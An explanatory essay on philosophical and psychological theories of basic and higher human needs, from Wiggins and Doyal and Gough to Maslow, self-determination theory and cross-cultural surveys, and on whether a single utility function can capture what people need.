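# Basic and non-basic human needs, and whether one utility function can stand for what people want

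## What is a need, and what makes one basic?

A need is something a person must have, do or be to avoid suffering harm or falling short in some important way. Food, water and sleep are the usual examples. People also arrange much of their lives around things they can survive without, such as love, music or a vocation. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether these are needs too, how widely people share them, and how much they matter compared with food and safety. This disagreement affects governments and companies building AI systems, which have to decide what they are trying to bring about for people. One common way to specify such an objective is to give every possible outcome a number. Whether any set of numbers could adequately represent what people need depends a good deal on what needs are.

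Aristotle discussed needs as a kind of necessity, and Marx wanted a communist society to provide for each person according to their needs. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists with ties to the World Bank built theories of basic needs and used them to measure poverty in developing countries (Pölzler 2021, *Basic needs in normative contexts*). The capability approach, which looks at what people are free to do and to be, has since largely replaced these theories in development policy, although interest in needs has recently revived.

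### Needs and wants

People want many things they do not need, and they can need things they do not want. In *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, the social policy scholar Ian Gough (2014) gives the example of a diabetic who needs insulin to avoid serious harm even if she has never heard of it. Someone's preference for Bowie over the Beatles depends on their beliefs and attitudes, but their need for clean water depends on how human bodies work and what the water does for them, so they can be mistaken about whether they need it.

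The line between needs and wants changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* observes that refrigerators, central heating and internet access all began as things people merely wanted, and many now regard them as needs. But a need still seems to be more than a want that society has come to expect will be met. Once employers take applications only online, a person without a connection loses the chance of a job, which is a real loss whatever anyone expects.

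Calling something a need also does not settle how much it matters. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment and an extension to their library. The equipment looks like a need because it serves their health. The extension satisfies only an informed desire, because wanting it depends on aims specific to scholars. Yet the scholars care more about the extension, and Griffin thought it would be odd to say that anyone was obliged to give them the equipment instead.

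### Barry's objection and Wiggins's reply

A need is instrumental if it depends on a goal that the person might never have had. Someone who wants to light a cigarette needs a match, but only as long as they want to smoke. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, contrasts this with the need for a toothbrush, a friend or the rent money, which carries more weight in practical decisions. These are categorical needs (many authors write "absolute"), things a person must have whatever else they want. A toothbrush is a means to healthy teeth, but nobody can escape the need for healthy teeth by giving up a plan. The clearest case is food, which, as Pölzler points out, a hunger striker still needs despite having resolved not to eat.

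The difference matters for what people owe one another. An arsonist may need a match, but that gives nobody a reason to provide one, whereas a migraine sufferer's need for a painkiller seems to give bystanders a reason to help.

In *Political Argument*, the political philosopher Brian Barry (1965) denied that needs have any such special standing. He argued that when someone says A needs X, a listener can always ask what for, because the full claim is "A needs X in order to Y". If X matters only because it leads to Y, the case for providing X can be no better than the case for Y. Barry conceded that when A is a person, the context usually narrows Y down to something like health. But he still considered need derivative, and held that "the only interesting questions arise in connection with the ends".

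David Wiggins, a British philosopher whose essay "Claims of Need" has shaped most later work on the subject, replied that Barry had missed a second sense of "need". In the instrumental sense, a need can serve almost any purpose, and the speaker has to say which. In the categorical sense, to say that a person needs X is to say that they will suffer harm without X. Avoiding harm is part of what the claim means, so a listener doesn't have to ask what X is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the contrast with a hat and a diaper. If Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask why, and the answer might be to avoid sunburn. If a baby needs its diaper changed, asking why shows a misunderstanding of what a baby is.

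Ordinary speech gives Wiggins some support. One can say without contradiction that Mary needs $200 to buy a dress and that she does not really need $200. Brandon, in *The Philosophy of Need*, attributes this to an omission rather than a second meaning of "need". Such claims leave out the purpose, Y, and listeners with no clue to it assume survival or the avoidance of harm, because those are the only purposes they can ascribe to a stranger. Brandon also argues that planners who say a city needs more motorways mean that life cannot go on in roughly its present way without them, not that people will perish. If "need" always implied serious harm, the planners' claim would be false, and an official could dismiss many other claims by asking "do you really need that?" until only bare survival was left. Brandon would rather make people state the Y and argue about its worth.

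Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, also thinks one meaning of "need" is enough. Like "must", it means that something is necessary by some standard, and the standard varies with the subject. Hillary Clinton needed 2,383 delegates by the rules of a nomination contest, and a triangle needs three sides by the standard of logic. Clinton also needs water, and here the standard is plausibly her own good, in particular avoiding harm.

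McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, finds more than a verbal dispute here by separating two claims that Barry's side tends to run together. The first is that whatever people need, they need for something. The second is that every need depends on somebody's goal. A plant has no goals, yet it needs water, and would need it even if no one cared whether it lived. The Y can therefore be an outcome, such as staying alive, that is nobody's purpose, so a person can accept the first claim and reject the second. Whether they accept the second affects what they say about particular cases. McLeod cites Liss, who holds that a man who intends to starve himself to death does not need food. That is hard to believe, since his plan will succeed only because he needs food.

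McLeod's distinction answers only part of Barry's objection. Barry's main concern was whether a need can justify action by itself, and one can agree that a weed needs water without having any reason to water it. Fletcher argues similarly, against philosophers who want to rebuild morality around needs, that if needing something means requiring it to avoid harm, then harm is the more fundamental idea. This part of the objection looks sound. It does little to undermine the distinction between instrumental and categorical needs, though, because people cannot give up their liability to harm as they can give up smoking. Instead, it shifts the argument to which harms count.

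### Where the main accounts draw the line

Harm is a drop below some level, and philosophers disagree about what that level is. Fletcher remarks that literal survival seems too low and flourishing too high. Colton draws on everyday talk, in which we ask what a friend is missing when we hear that they are not quite doing well, and stop asking when we hear that things are going well. To Colton, this suggests that a person needs whatever would bring their life closer to going well, which includes far more than food. Colton grants that intuitions may vary, and that philosophers who write about "basic" or "vital" needs usually have a lower or narrower standard in mind. The five most influential accounts use "basic" in different ways.

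Wiggins grades needs on several scales. One is how grave the harm is if the need goes unmet. A need is also more or less entrenched, meaning that it resists change, and more or less substitutable, meaning that something else could take its place. Road planners around London in the late 1960s held that people needed motorways, in part to reach places such as supermarkets. Wiggins answered that the lasting need was for access to the facilities people often use, which could be provided in other ways, so the supposed need for a motorway was substitutable. For Wiggins, a need is basic if it results from a law of nature, an unalterable fact about the environment or a fact about the human constitution, as the need for water does. It is vital if the harm is grave, the need is entrenched and substitutes are scarce. Only vital needs have the moral importance that Wiggins is looking for. Because "basic"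 describes a need's source and "vital" its importance, a need can be one without being the other. Wiggins accepted that human beings don't need a retinue of a hundred knights, but that King Lear, an abdicated king with dangerous daughters, did.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt sorted needs in 1984 by their relation to desire. A free volitional need serves a desire that the person could drop, such as the need for a ticket to see a film. A constrained volitional need serves a desire that the person cannot get rid of, as in Frankfurt's example of addiction. A non-volitional need does not depend on desire, as when a sick person needs medicine. Frankfurt held that going without does harm only when the need is constrained or non-volitional, and that only these needs have moral force. How many people share a need does not affect how he classifies it. His definition of a constrained need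 would seem, awkwardly, to group a composer who could not stop wanting to write music with an addict.

David Braybrooke (1987) counts something as a basic need if a person without it could not carry out the roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. Someone who never has children still has the needs that go with parenthood, because the aim is to give people a genuine choice about taking up the role. His list includes a life-supporting relation to the environment, whatever keeps the body intact, companionship, education, social acceptance and recognition, sexual activity, recreation and freedom from harassment. Braybrooke calls widely shared needs of this kind, such as periodic rest, "course-of-life needs" because people typically have them over the course of a life, whatever their projects. He calls needs that come with a particular project, such as a climber's need for rope, "adventitious".

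Len Doyal and Ian Gough, in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), asked what a person must have in order to pursue any goals at all, in any culture. They defined serious harm as "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good", and identified two basic needs, physical health and autonomy. Physical health requires more than survival, since a crash victim in a deep coma on life support is alive but cannot pursue any goals. Autonomy is the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on mental health, an understanding of one's own culture, and some opportunity to take part in activities that matter in that culture. A severely depressed person who can no longer decide anything lacks autonomy, even if they are well fed.

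Under the two basic needs Doyal and Gough placed eleven intermediate ones. Six of them mainly serve health:

- nutritious food and clean water
- protective housing
- a safe place to live
- a safe place to work
- safe birth control and child-bearing
- appropriate health care

The other five mainly serve autonomy. They are security in childhood, close relationships, physical security, economic security and education. Gough is explicit that this is a theory of what people require, not what drives them, so he distinguishes it from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which is a theory of motivation.

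David Miller agrees with Wiggins that needs are what people must have to avoid harm, but thinks people are also harmed when they cannot live a minimally decent life in their own society. For Miller, basic needs are the conditions of a decent life in any society, such as food. Societal needs are the additional conditions in a particular society, such as literacy in a technologically advanced one. Adam Smith made a similar point in *The Wealth of Nations*, where he counted as necessaries whatever custom makes it indecent for respectable people, even of the lowest rank, to go without. Miller insists that societal needs are still objective. A person who cannot read is badly placed in a modern city, whatever anyone thinks, though they might have managed well in a village a thousand years ago.

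### Needs and satisfiers

Most need theorists separate a need from its satisfiers, the particular things that meet it for a given person or society. This is their answer to the objection that lists like these ignore how needs differ from place to place. Everyone needs food, but many cuisines can provide it. Everyone needs protection from environmental hazards, but sensible precautions for Inuit differ from those in a country full of mosquitoes. Satisfiers also vary within one society. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, some people meet their need for recreation by listening to music, while for others "nothing short of mountain walking will do".

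To avoid vagueness, Doyal and Gough look for properties that satisfiers share everywhere. Calories are one example, since most foods supply them and every body uses them. Their intermediate needs are categories of these shared properties. Identifying the properties takes scientific knowledge, and Gough adds that experts must also draw on the experience of the people whose needs they are assessing, or they will produce oppressive or absurd results.

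It is hard to decide how generally to describe a need. Colton imagines someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt, who could be saved by a campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy. On Wiggins's definition, the person needs none of the three, because each has an alternative. They need only something that will keep them warm or carry them to safety. Colton considers this a fault in the definition, since anyone in that position would say they needed a fire. Someone who distinguishes needs from their satisfiers could reply that the general description names the need and the fire is one way to meet it. Both ways of talking make sense, but a sufficiently general description will make almost any two people's needs the same, which can mislead. For example, a music lover and a mountain walker both need recreation, but a concert ticket won't meet the walker's need.

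### Three meanings of "non-basic"

The accounts use "basic" differently, so "non-basic" is ambiguous too. It can mean "not needed for survival", which makes companionship and autonomy non-basic, since people can stay alive in solitude or under another person's complete control. But hardly any of the main theorists limit basic needs to survival. Braybrooke lists companionship as a basic need, and Doyal and Gough count autonomy as one of only two.

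A need may also be non-basic because not everyone has it. Pölzler reports that most researchers treat basic needs as universal, or nearly so. By that standard, the needs for literacy and for a climber's rope are not basic, and neither are what some philosophers call personal needs, which follow from one person's own commitments. The need for insulin is not universal either, even though it is a matter of life and death for those who have it, but one can redescribe insulin as a means of satisfying the universal need for health.

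A need may also be non-basic because it does not come from human nature. This differs from not being universal, though the two are easy to confuse. Nearly everyone alive today needs some money, but that comes from the way societies work, not from human biology. Safe child-bearing is a need that does come from human biology, yet only some people ever have it. It is also unclear why an origin in human nature should matter so much. The philosopher Soran Reader argued that, at least in moral philosophy, needs rooted in common human nature have no special standing, though she thought it understandable that public policy should concentrate on widely recognised needs.

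The most useful policy is to call a need "basic" only if all human beings share it because of how they are made and the world they live in. A need is "non-basic", or "higher", if it goes beyond survival and health or if not everyone has it. Higher needs are often intellectual or emotional. These labels overlap, since companionship may well be both universal and higher, though whether it is universal is partly a question for psychology.

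### Utility functions

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better or preferred outcomes. Suppose Ana can spend Saturday writing songs, seeing friends or doing her taxes, and likes these in that order. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 90, 10 and 4, because so far only the order of the numbers matters. The scores do not show why she prefers songwriting, which might be a passing whim or something whose loss would seriously damage her life. Economists usually also assume that a small gain in one good can always make up for a small loss of another. Gough denies that this is true of needs, since more education does not help someone who is starving.

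Anyone who writes an objective on other people's behalf must decide whether to base it on what those people want or what they need. These can differ, as when a diabetic who has never heard of insulin needs it but doesn't want it. If the writer counts only needs that everyone shares, Ana will have food and shelter, but the objective may give no weight to her songs.

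## Do people's goals come from needs beyond the basic ones?

Ana would rather spend Saturday writing songs than seeing friends, perhaps because she needs something that songwriting gives her. That explanation could mean any of three things:

- A need caused her to take up songwriting.
- Songwriting is a way for her to meet a need, whatever made her take it up.
- Songwriting does her good only if it meets a need.

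Each of these claims can be true without the others. A man who joins a running club to win a bet may make friends there, so the club meets a need that played no part in his decision to join. A lonely teenager may try to get rich out of a need for acceptance and find that money does not bring it. If a firework display can brighten the evening of someone who lacked nothing, people can benefit from things that meet no need.

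### Wanting and needing

Psychologists use "need" both for what drives people and for what they have to get, which adds to the confusion. In 2011 the American psychologist Kennon Sheldon proposed a two-process model that includes both. In *Implicit motives and basic psychological needs*, Schüler, Baumann and colleagues present the model as a way to connect two research traditions.

One research tradition goes back to David McClelland, whose followers study motives for achievement, affiliation and power. They think these motives grow out of rewarding experiences early in life and are stronger in some people than in others. Because the motives work largely outside awareness, researchers ask people to write stories about pictures and then score the themes. The other tradition is self-determination theory. Its founders, Deci and Ryan (2000), hold that everyone needs certain experiences, much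 as everyone needs food, even if some people seek those experiences less strongly than others.

In Sheldon's model, a motive leads someone to act, the action may bring an experience the person requires, and that experience rewards the action and keeps the person well. This sequence can fail. Schüler and colleagues describe a careerist who sees herself as a successful loner with no need of other people. She wants achievement far more than company, but in Deci and Ryan's view she still needs company.

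Sheldon and Julia Schüler tested parts of this in four studies. People with a stronger affiliation motive reported feeling closer to others, and people who described themselves as keen to achieve reported feeling more competent. In one study, achievement themes in the picture stories did not predict feelings of competence. People who felt close to others and competent had more good moods and fewer bad ones, whether or not they had especially wanted these experiences. Wanting an experience therefore helped people to get it, but did not increase how much they benefited from it. Because people reported both their experiences and their moods, a cheerful temperament might explain part of the link. Other researchers have found that people do gain more from an experience when they have a matching motive, at least over short periods and within one activity, so it remains open whether needs differ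 in strength.

Sheldon argued that a want can become warped or weaker when the need behind it goes unmet for years. But some of the developmental studies that Schüler and colleagues review found stronger motives after deprivation. Teenagers who had grown up in institutions had stronger affiliation motives than teenagers living with their parents. Mothers who rated themselves as unresponsive to their five-year-olds tended to have children whose affiliation motive was stronger at 31. These findings are some evidence that people can come to want something because they lacked it, even when they could survive without it. However, children in institutions differ from other children in many ways.

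If going without affection can either strengthen or weaken the wish for it, nobody can infer people's needs from their wants alone. A theorist can also defend a theory of needs too easily, by claiming that frustration has weakened the want in anyone who doesn't want company. A fairer test is whether such people do worse without company.

### Maslow's five sets of needs

The best-known theory that traces goals to needs is older than Sheldon's model by almost seventy years. Maslow (1943), in *A Theory of Human Motivation*, sorted human needs into five sets:

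- physiological needs, such as food and water
- safety, including stability and a predictable routine
- love, affection and belonging
- esteem, meaning both self-respect and the respect of others
- self-actualisation, or becoming everything that one is capable of becoming

Maslow held that the sets of needs form a hierarchy in which the lower ones take precedence. Someone who lacks everything will want food above all, and will forget the urge to write poetry or an interest in American history. Once food is secure, safety becomes the main concern, then love, and so on. The unmet need shapes a person's attention, memory and plans, and even their idea of the future. To a starving man, utopia is a place with plenty to eat. Needs stop motivating people once they are met, so someone who is well fed, safe and loved will mostly pursue other things.

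Sources disagree about which of the five needs Maslow considered basic. Penn State's course page *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* counts only physiological and safety needs as "basic-level" and calls the rest "higher-order". Maslow's own summary lists all five as basic. He did call the later ones "higher", in quotation marks, but he used "basic" to separate people's ultimate goals from their everyday conscious desires. A desire for ice cream might be only a wish to cool the mouth, or it might indirectly express a desire for love, in which case Maslow thought it mattered a great deal. He believed that frustrating a trivial desire does no psychological damage, whereas frustrating a basic need can make a person ill. By this standard, even a poet's need to write counts as basic.

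Of Maslow's sets of needs, self-actualisation comes closest to Ana's songs. Maslow wrote that a musician must make music "if he is to be ultimately happy". The need takes a different form in each person, and may lead one to athletics, another to inventing and another to being an ideal mother. Maslow also proposed, more tentatively, that people desire to know and to understand. He noticed that people often pursue knowledge even when it puts them in great danger, which is hard to explain if they want it only as a means to safety. He admitted that his evidence of a strong desire to know came only from intelligent people.

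Maslow's hierarchy is looser than most retellings suggest. He thought that most people have partly met all five sets of needs at once, and illustrated this with invented figures: an average citizen might have met 85 per cent of their physiological needs, 50 per cent of their love needs and 10 per cent of their need for self-actualisation. He also listed exceptions. Some people seem driven to create even when more pressing needs are unmet. Others, after long unemployment, may be content for life if they can get enough food. A man might give up his job to keep his self-respect, then, after six months of near-starvation, be willing to take it back even if he loses his self-respect. Maslow added that his claim was about which of two missing things a person will want more, and that people do not always act on what they want.

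Maslow's theory has so many qualifications that it is hard to say what behaviour would count against it. He acknowledged that he had little evidence, mostly from clinical experience, and proposed the theory as a framework for research.

In the 1960s Maslow extended his hierarchy of needs with what he called meta-needs. He thought that people who have met their other needs are drawn to values such as truth, beauty and justice, in no fixed order, and that those who go without these values suffer ailments such as cynicism and a loss of meaning. If he was right, many of the things people give up comfort for are themselves needs. But Maslow chose the people he studied because he already considered them self-actualising. Unsurprisingly, they cared about truth and beauty, and studying them can't show that everyone else would come to care in the same way.

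### A survey of 123 countries

In 2011, Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested Maslow's ideas on a much larger scale, using interviews that the polling company Gallup had conducted between 2005 and 2010 with 60,865 people in 123 countries. They studied six needs similar to Maslow's: food and shelter, safety, social support and love, respect, mastery, and autonomy. They measured these with simple questions, such as whether people had had enough money for food in the past year, felt safe walking alone, had someone to count on in an emergency, or had learned something the day before. People also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, a measure psychologists call life evaluation, and reported their recent feelings.

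People who had met more of the needs were better off in every region of the world, but different needs were linked to different outcomes. Life evaluation was most closely linked to food and shelter, the only needs Tay and Diener called "basic". Positive feelings such as enjoyment were most closely linked to love and respect, and negative feelings such as worry and sadness to a lack of food and shelter, respect or autonomy. People also rated their own lives more highly when others in their country had met their needs.

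The higher needs mattered even when the lower ones were unmet. Tay and Diener found that the link between each need and well-being was largely the same whether or not people had met their other needs, so hungry people with friends tended to feel better than hungry people without them. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was "largely correct", since the needs Maslow listed are linked to happiness all over the world. But he said people could report good relationships and self-actualisation even when their needs for food and safety were not fully met, which he called an important departure from Maslow.

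This result counts heavily against a popular version of Maslow, in which love and respect can do nothing for people until they have enough to eat. It counts less against what Maslow wrote, because he was describing what people want, which the survey did not measure. A starving woman might think of nothing but food and still be better off for having a sister nearby. Because the survey did not measure what people want, it also can't show that needs cause their goals.

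The difference between life evaluation and feelings may also come partly from the time periods the questions covered. The questions about food covered the past year, while the questions about feelings and several of those about love, respect and learning covered only the day before. Someone who had a good day would probably report both respect and enjoyment. Gallup also interviewed people at a single point in time, so the data can't rule out that happier people found it easier to make friends and win respect.

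### Three psychological needs and a candidate fourth

Maslow based his list of needs on clinical impressions. Self-determination theorists have tried to set rules for what counts as a need, and so far they accept three. Autonomy is the experience of being the origin of one's own actions, which is compatible with relying on other people. Competence is the experience of dealing effectively with one's surroundings. Relatedness is the experience of caring for others and having them care in return. These needs are non-basic in that they go beyond survival, but the theorists call them basic because they believe everyone has them.

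Among the criteria that Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, set out for a basic psychological need are these:

- It is inherent, meaning that it evolved because meeting it helped our ancestors.
- It is distinct, so it does not arise only because some other need has gone unmet.
- It is universal, in that meeting or frustrating it predicts how well people do whatever their culture, their personality or the strength of their desire for it.
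- Its effects are pervasive, showing up in how people think, feel and behave.

A wish for fame that arises only in people who felt rejected as children would not count as a distinct need, since what they lack is relatedness. The requirement that needs be universal excludes the most candidates from the list. It also separates needs from wants by definition, because relatedness counts as a need only if even a loner who is indifferent to company does worse without it.

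Frank Martela and Richard Ryan used such criteria to assess a plausible fourth need, beneficence, which is the sense of having a good effect on other people. Researchers already knew that people who help others tend to feel better. In *The Benefits of Benevolence* (2015), Martela and Ryan examined whether helping improves well-being in its own right or only by making the helper feel autonomous, competent and close to others. They found that beneficence was linked to greater well-being even after accounting for the other three needs.

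A need also counts as basic only if people are harmed when it is frustrated. In *Distinguishing between basic psychological needs and basic wellness enhancers* (2020), Martela and Ryan first surveyed 332 people to develop a scale of beneficence frustration, the sense of having a bad effect on others. They then gave the scale to two more groups, of 444 and 426 people. Those who scored higher had more negative moods, depression, anxiety and physical symptoms, but these links disappeared once Martela and Ryan adjusted for how frustrated people were in their autonomy, competence and relatedness. They concluded that beneficence may be a "basic wellness enhancer", something that makes people better off but whose absence does no separate harm.

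The distinction is a good one because it keeps the link between needs and harm, but it is less certain that beneficence is classified correctly. Suppose a man hurts other people, feels cut off from them as a result, and becomes depressed. Adjusting for relatedness would then remove the link between his conduct and his depression, even though his conduct led to it. Surveys taken at one time cannot rule this out. The scale also measured the sense of doing harm, which is different from having no chance to do good. A retired nurse might suffer from having nobody to look after without feeling that she had hurt anyone.

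The list doesn't include songwriting, knowledge, beauty or a vocation. A self-determination theorist would treat these as satisfiers, or ways of meeting needs. Writing songs might give Ana autonomy and competence, and if so, pottery could in principle do the same. Maslow claimed that a musician must make music, which would make pottery a much less likely substitute.

### From a need to a goal

None of this explains how a need as general as competence becomes a goal as specific as finishing a song by Saturday. The psychologist Carol Dweck proposed an answer in *From needs to goals and representations* (2017).

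Dweck started with three basic needs: acceptance by other people, a predictable world, and competence. She thought these were present from very early in life and could not be reduced to anything simpler. As a child develops, pairs of them combine into compound needs. The need for trust comes from acceptance and predictability, the need for control from predictability and competence, and the need for self-esteem and status from acceptance and competence. All of these needs contribute to a need for self-coherence, the sense of being an intact person in a world that makes sense.

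People set goals to meet these needs. As they pursue those goals, they form mental representations of what happened, which Dweck divided into beliefs, emotions and tendencies to act. These representations influence which goals people set next and, over time, become much of what others recognise as a personality.

A doctoral student may want to publish her first paper because she needs to feel competent and accepted by other people, and in her field a publication offers both, along with some status. A young carpenter with the same needs might want to build a staircase that older carpenters admire. If a journal rejects the student's paper with two harsh reviews, she may believe that she isn't cut out for research, remember the humiliation, and get into the habit of putting off writing. Her next goal might then be to find a job in which nobody reviews her work. But if her supervisor shows her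 a drawer full of his own rejection letters, she may conclude that rejection is routine, and her next goal might be to revise the paper and send it elsewhere.

The student has the same needs and starts with the same goal in both versions, but she ends up wanting different things. Her needs would explain why she wants some kind of success and approval. Her surroundings and experience would explain why she wants a journal article in particular and whether she keeps wanting one, neither of which could be predicted from her needs alone.

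Dweck built the theory from findings in several fields, but the whole sequence from need to goal to representation has yet to be tested directly. Psychologists who agree that needs lead to goals also disagree about which needs do so. Unlike Deci and Ryan, Dweck counts predictability as basic and leaves out autonomy.

### Goals that may serve no need

People may instead pick up many of their goals from upbringing, imitation or their own judgement, with no need behind them. The American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a motive can persist after its original cause is gone, which he called functional autonomy. For example, a man may go to sea to earn a living and still long for the sea when he is retired and comfortable. Maslow listed the relation between his theory and Allport's among the problems he had not dealt with.

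People also copy goals. The French critic René Girard thought we learn what to want by watching what other people want. Butera, Dompnier and Darnon (2024), in *Achievement Goals*, take a more moderate position. They connect achievement goals to a basic need for competence and to the value a society places on achievement, and they study how social influence shapes these goals. A school that ranks its pupils gives them a reason to outdo their classmates, whereas another school might encourage them simply to understand algebra. Both goals involve competence, so the need for competence cannot explain why a pupil has one and not the other.

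People also adopt some goals because they think them worthwhile. Maslow discussed martyrs, who give up everything for an ideal, and suggested that people who were secure and loved in early life can better tolerate unmet needs. That may explain how martyrs bear what happens to them, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to serve the ideal. The simplest explanation is that they believed in it.

Need theorists can reply that these goals still serve needs, because the sailor misses the competence and companionship he had at sea and the martyr wants self-respect. Perhaps so, but almost any activity involves some competence or some contact with other people. A need described in general enough terms will fit every goal, even goals it didn't cause. Maslow himself denied that all behaviour comes from needs, and gave the springy walk of a healthy man as an example of behaviour that has no purpose.

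Needs beyond survival probably cause some goals. The best example is the wish for company, which appears early in life and in some studies is stronger in people who went without affection. Nobody has shown that needs cause all goals, or even most specific ones. The idea that goals are often ways of meeting needs has better support, because people who want closeness or success tend to report getting it. But someone devoted to her career may reach every goal she sets while her need for other people goes unmet.

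The claim that reaching a goal benefits a person only if it meets a need is the hardest to defend. Deci and Ryan have good reason to think that the benefits of success depend partly on needs, which would explain why some people with brilliant careers feel that something important is missing. But "only" is too strong. If Martela and Ryan are right about beneficence, helping a stranger can improve the helper's life even if the helper would have come to no harm without doing it. Researchers also measure benefit by how people feel and how they rate their lives, which may not capture everything that makes a life good. Ana's songs could therefore be good for her whether or not she needs to write them.

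## How much do higher needs differ from one person to another?

Ana may need to write songs, but her brother Luis has never wanted to write one. They could differ in any of these ways:

- They have the same need but different satisfiers. Both need to make things, and Luis restores furniture.
- They have the same need at different strengths. Ana is miserable after a week without making anything, Luis only after a year.
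- They have different needs. Ana comes to harm if she never makes anything, and Luis doesn't, however long he goes without.

Suppose a theorist claims that everyone needs to create something. Luis would be a counterexample only if he could live his whole life without making anything and be no worse off for it. His furniture fits the claim, because restoring a chair is a way of creating something. The claim could also still be true if he could go a year without making anything before he suffered.

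That is hard to establish, because a defender of the claim can say that the harm hasn't appeared yet, or that Luis has been meeting the need all along by cooking. Most researchers have measured something easier, such as what people enjoy, what they consider important or which life they would choose.

### Murray's shared needs

The American psychologist Henry Murray argued in *Explorations in Personality* (1938) that people share one set of needs but differ in personality because a given need matters more to some people than to others. Some needs are bodily, such as the needs for air and water. Others are psychological, including achievement, order, affiliation, play and "cognizance", the need to ask questions and gain knowledge. Unlike Maslow, Murray did not arrange needs in a hierarchy. A person can have a strong need for one thing and a weak need for another, and needs can conflict, as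 when someone with a strong need for dominance drives away the friends they also need.

Murray used "need" to mean a drive that can move someone to act, so his theory is mainly about what people pursue. He thought much of this drive was unconscious. He and Christiana Morgan devised a picture-story test of the kind McClelland's followers later used.

Critics complained that Murray had no objective criterion for what counts as a need. Without one, it is hard to tell a weak need from a missing one. If a man lives happily in a mess, Murray could say that his need for order is very weak, but could just as naturally say that he has no such need.

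### Thinking and feeling

The best-studied difference in intellectual needs is in the need for cognition, which John Cacioppo and Richard Petty named in 1982 and defined as a person's "tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful cognitive activity". They checked an early version of their questionnaire by giving it to university lecturers and assembly-line workers, and the lecturers scored higher. Most researchers now use a version with 18 statements. *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (2025) gives the example of a statement that one would rather do something that takes little thought than something sure to challenge one's thinking. People who agree with it get a lower score.

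Students with a higher need for cognition tend to get better grades, be more satisfied with their lives and stay in college. *Need for cognition, academic self-efficacy and parental education* (2025) adds that the trait helps predict who intends to go to college. It is less clear how strongly the trait correlates with intelligence. A meta-analysis from November 2025, *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, describes earlier results as varying considerably across studies.

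People differ a great deal in how much they enjoy thinking hard. But the questionnaire doesn't measure what happens to people who have nothing to think about, so it can't show that high scorers need intellectual work, in the sense that they are harmed without it. The link with life satisfaction doesn't show this either, because students have many chances to think, and those who enjoy thinking may be more satisfied for that reason. A better test would follow high and low scorers into equally monotonous jobs. If only the high scorers became unhappy, that would be good evidence that the two groups have different needs, or at least needs of very different strengths. The scores may also partly reflect people's circumstances, since someone who works long shifts on an assembly line probably has little desire to do puzzles afterwards.

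Gregory Maio and Victoria Esses proposed an emotional counterpart, the need for affect, in 2001. Their questionnaire covers people's wishes both to approach and to avoid emotional situations. People with a higher need for affect tended to hold more extreme attitudes, were more likely to choose emotional films, and became more involved in the public reaction to Princess Diana's death.

The wish to avoid emotion complicates Murray's picture of shared needs with different weights. Someone who dreads emotional scenes wants to avoid something other people seek, not just to have less of it. A film that gives one person a good cry could spoil another's evening. A shared need to keep feelings manageable would cover both people, but it is too general to show which film would suit each of them.

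### Do people benefit from meeting needs they don't value?

Self-determination theorists hold that people benefit from autonomy, competence and relatedness whether or not they want them. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) tested this directly in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*. If needs are just values that people learn from their culture, those who care most about a need should gain most from meeting it, and those who care little should gain little or nothing.

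Chen and colleagues' first study compared 324 Chinese high school students with 359 Belgian students in their first year of psychology. The students rated how fully they had met each need and how important it was to them, and answered questions about self-esteem and depression. In both countries, those who felt more autonomous and competent had higher well-being. Relatedness had no separate link with well-being after the researchers accounted for the other two needs. The link between meeting a need and well-being did not depend on how important students considered the need.

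The second study involved 1,051 university students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. This time the researchers also measured frustration, such as feeling excluded or like a failure, and asked how much students wanted each need met. Students who had met their needs reported more energy and satisfaction with life, while those whose needs were frustrated had more symptoms of depression. These patterns were statistically indistinguishable in the four countries. Again, students who said they did not much want to meet a need appeared to benefit from meeting it as much as anyone else.

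The results are good evidence that autonomy matters outside the West too, if autonomy means acting willingly rather than acting alone. A student in Beijing who follows her parents' advice because she trusts them can feel fully autonomous. Chen and colleagues had to drop some statements from their questionnaire to keep this distinction clear. One was about doing things "my own way", which they suspected implied independence from others when translated into Chinese.

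The studies are much weaker evidence about people who don't value these needs, because the samples probably included few of them. In the first study, the average importance ratings ranged from 3.93 to 4.68 out of 5. We can't learn much about someone who doesn't value friendship by comparing students who think it is very important with students who think it is fairly important. Some of the ratings were also unreliable, particularly the Chinese students' ratings of autonomy.

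The second study has a different problem, which is that a low score could reflect contentment as well as indifference. The researchers asked students how much they would like certain changes in their lives, such as feeling more liked and accepted. A student with plenty of close friends might well answer "not much", even though she would be distraught to lose them. Students who had met a need did tend to express less desire for it, so some of the low scorers must have been contented.

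More relevant evidence comes from people who keep others at a distance and say they do not need close relationships. Chen and colleagues cite 2006 work by Carvallo and Gabriel, who found that such people still benefit from closeness. Chen and colleagues add that in the studies where a matching motive increased the benefit, people with weaker motives also gained, but less. This favours the view that people share these three needs at different strengths, though it does not rule out exceptions. All of Chen and colleagues' participants were students, and, as with the Gallup survey, the happiness may have come first.

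### Choosing between kinds of life

Differences are easier to see when people have to give something up. The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and his colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a "psychologically rich" life, one full of interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. Young (2021) explains in *We've neglected the role of "psychological richness"* that people picked features from all three kinds when they could choose individual features for their ideal life. When they had to choose just one kind of life, between 49.7 and 69.9 per cent of people in each country chose the happy life and between 14.2 and 38.5 per cent the meaningful one, according to Scientific American. The rich life came last, with 7 per cent choosing it in Singapore and 17 per cent in Germany.

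Oishi's group also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they regretted most and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. Interesting experiences may therefore matter to many people who would still put happiness first.

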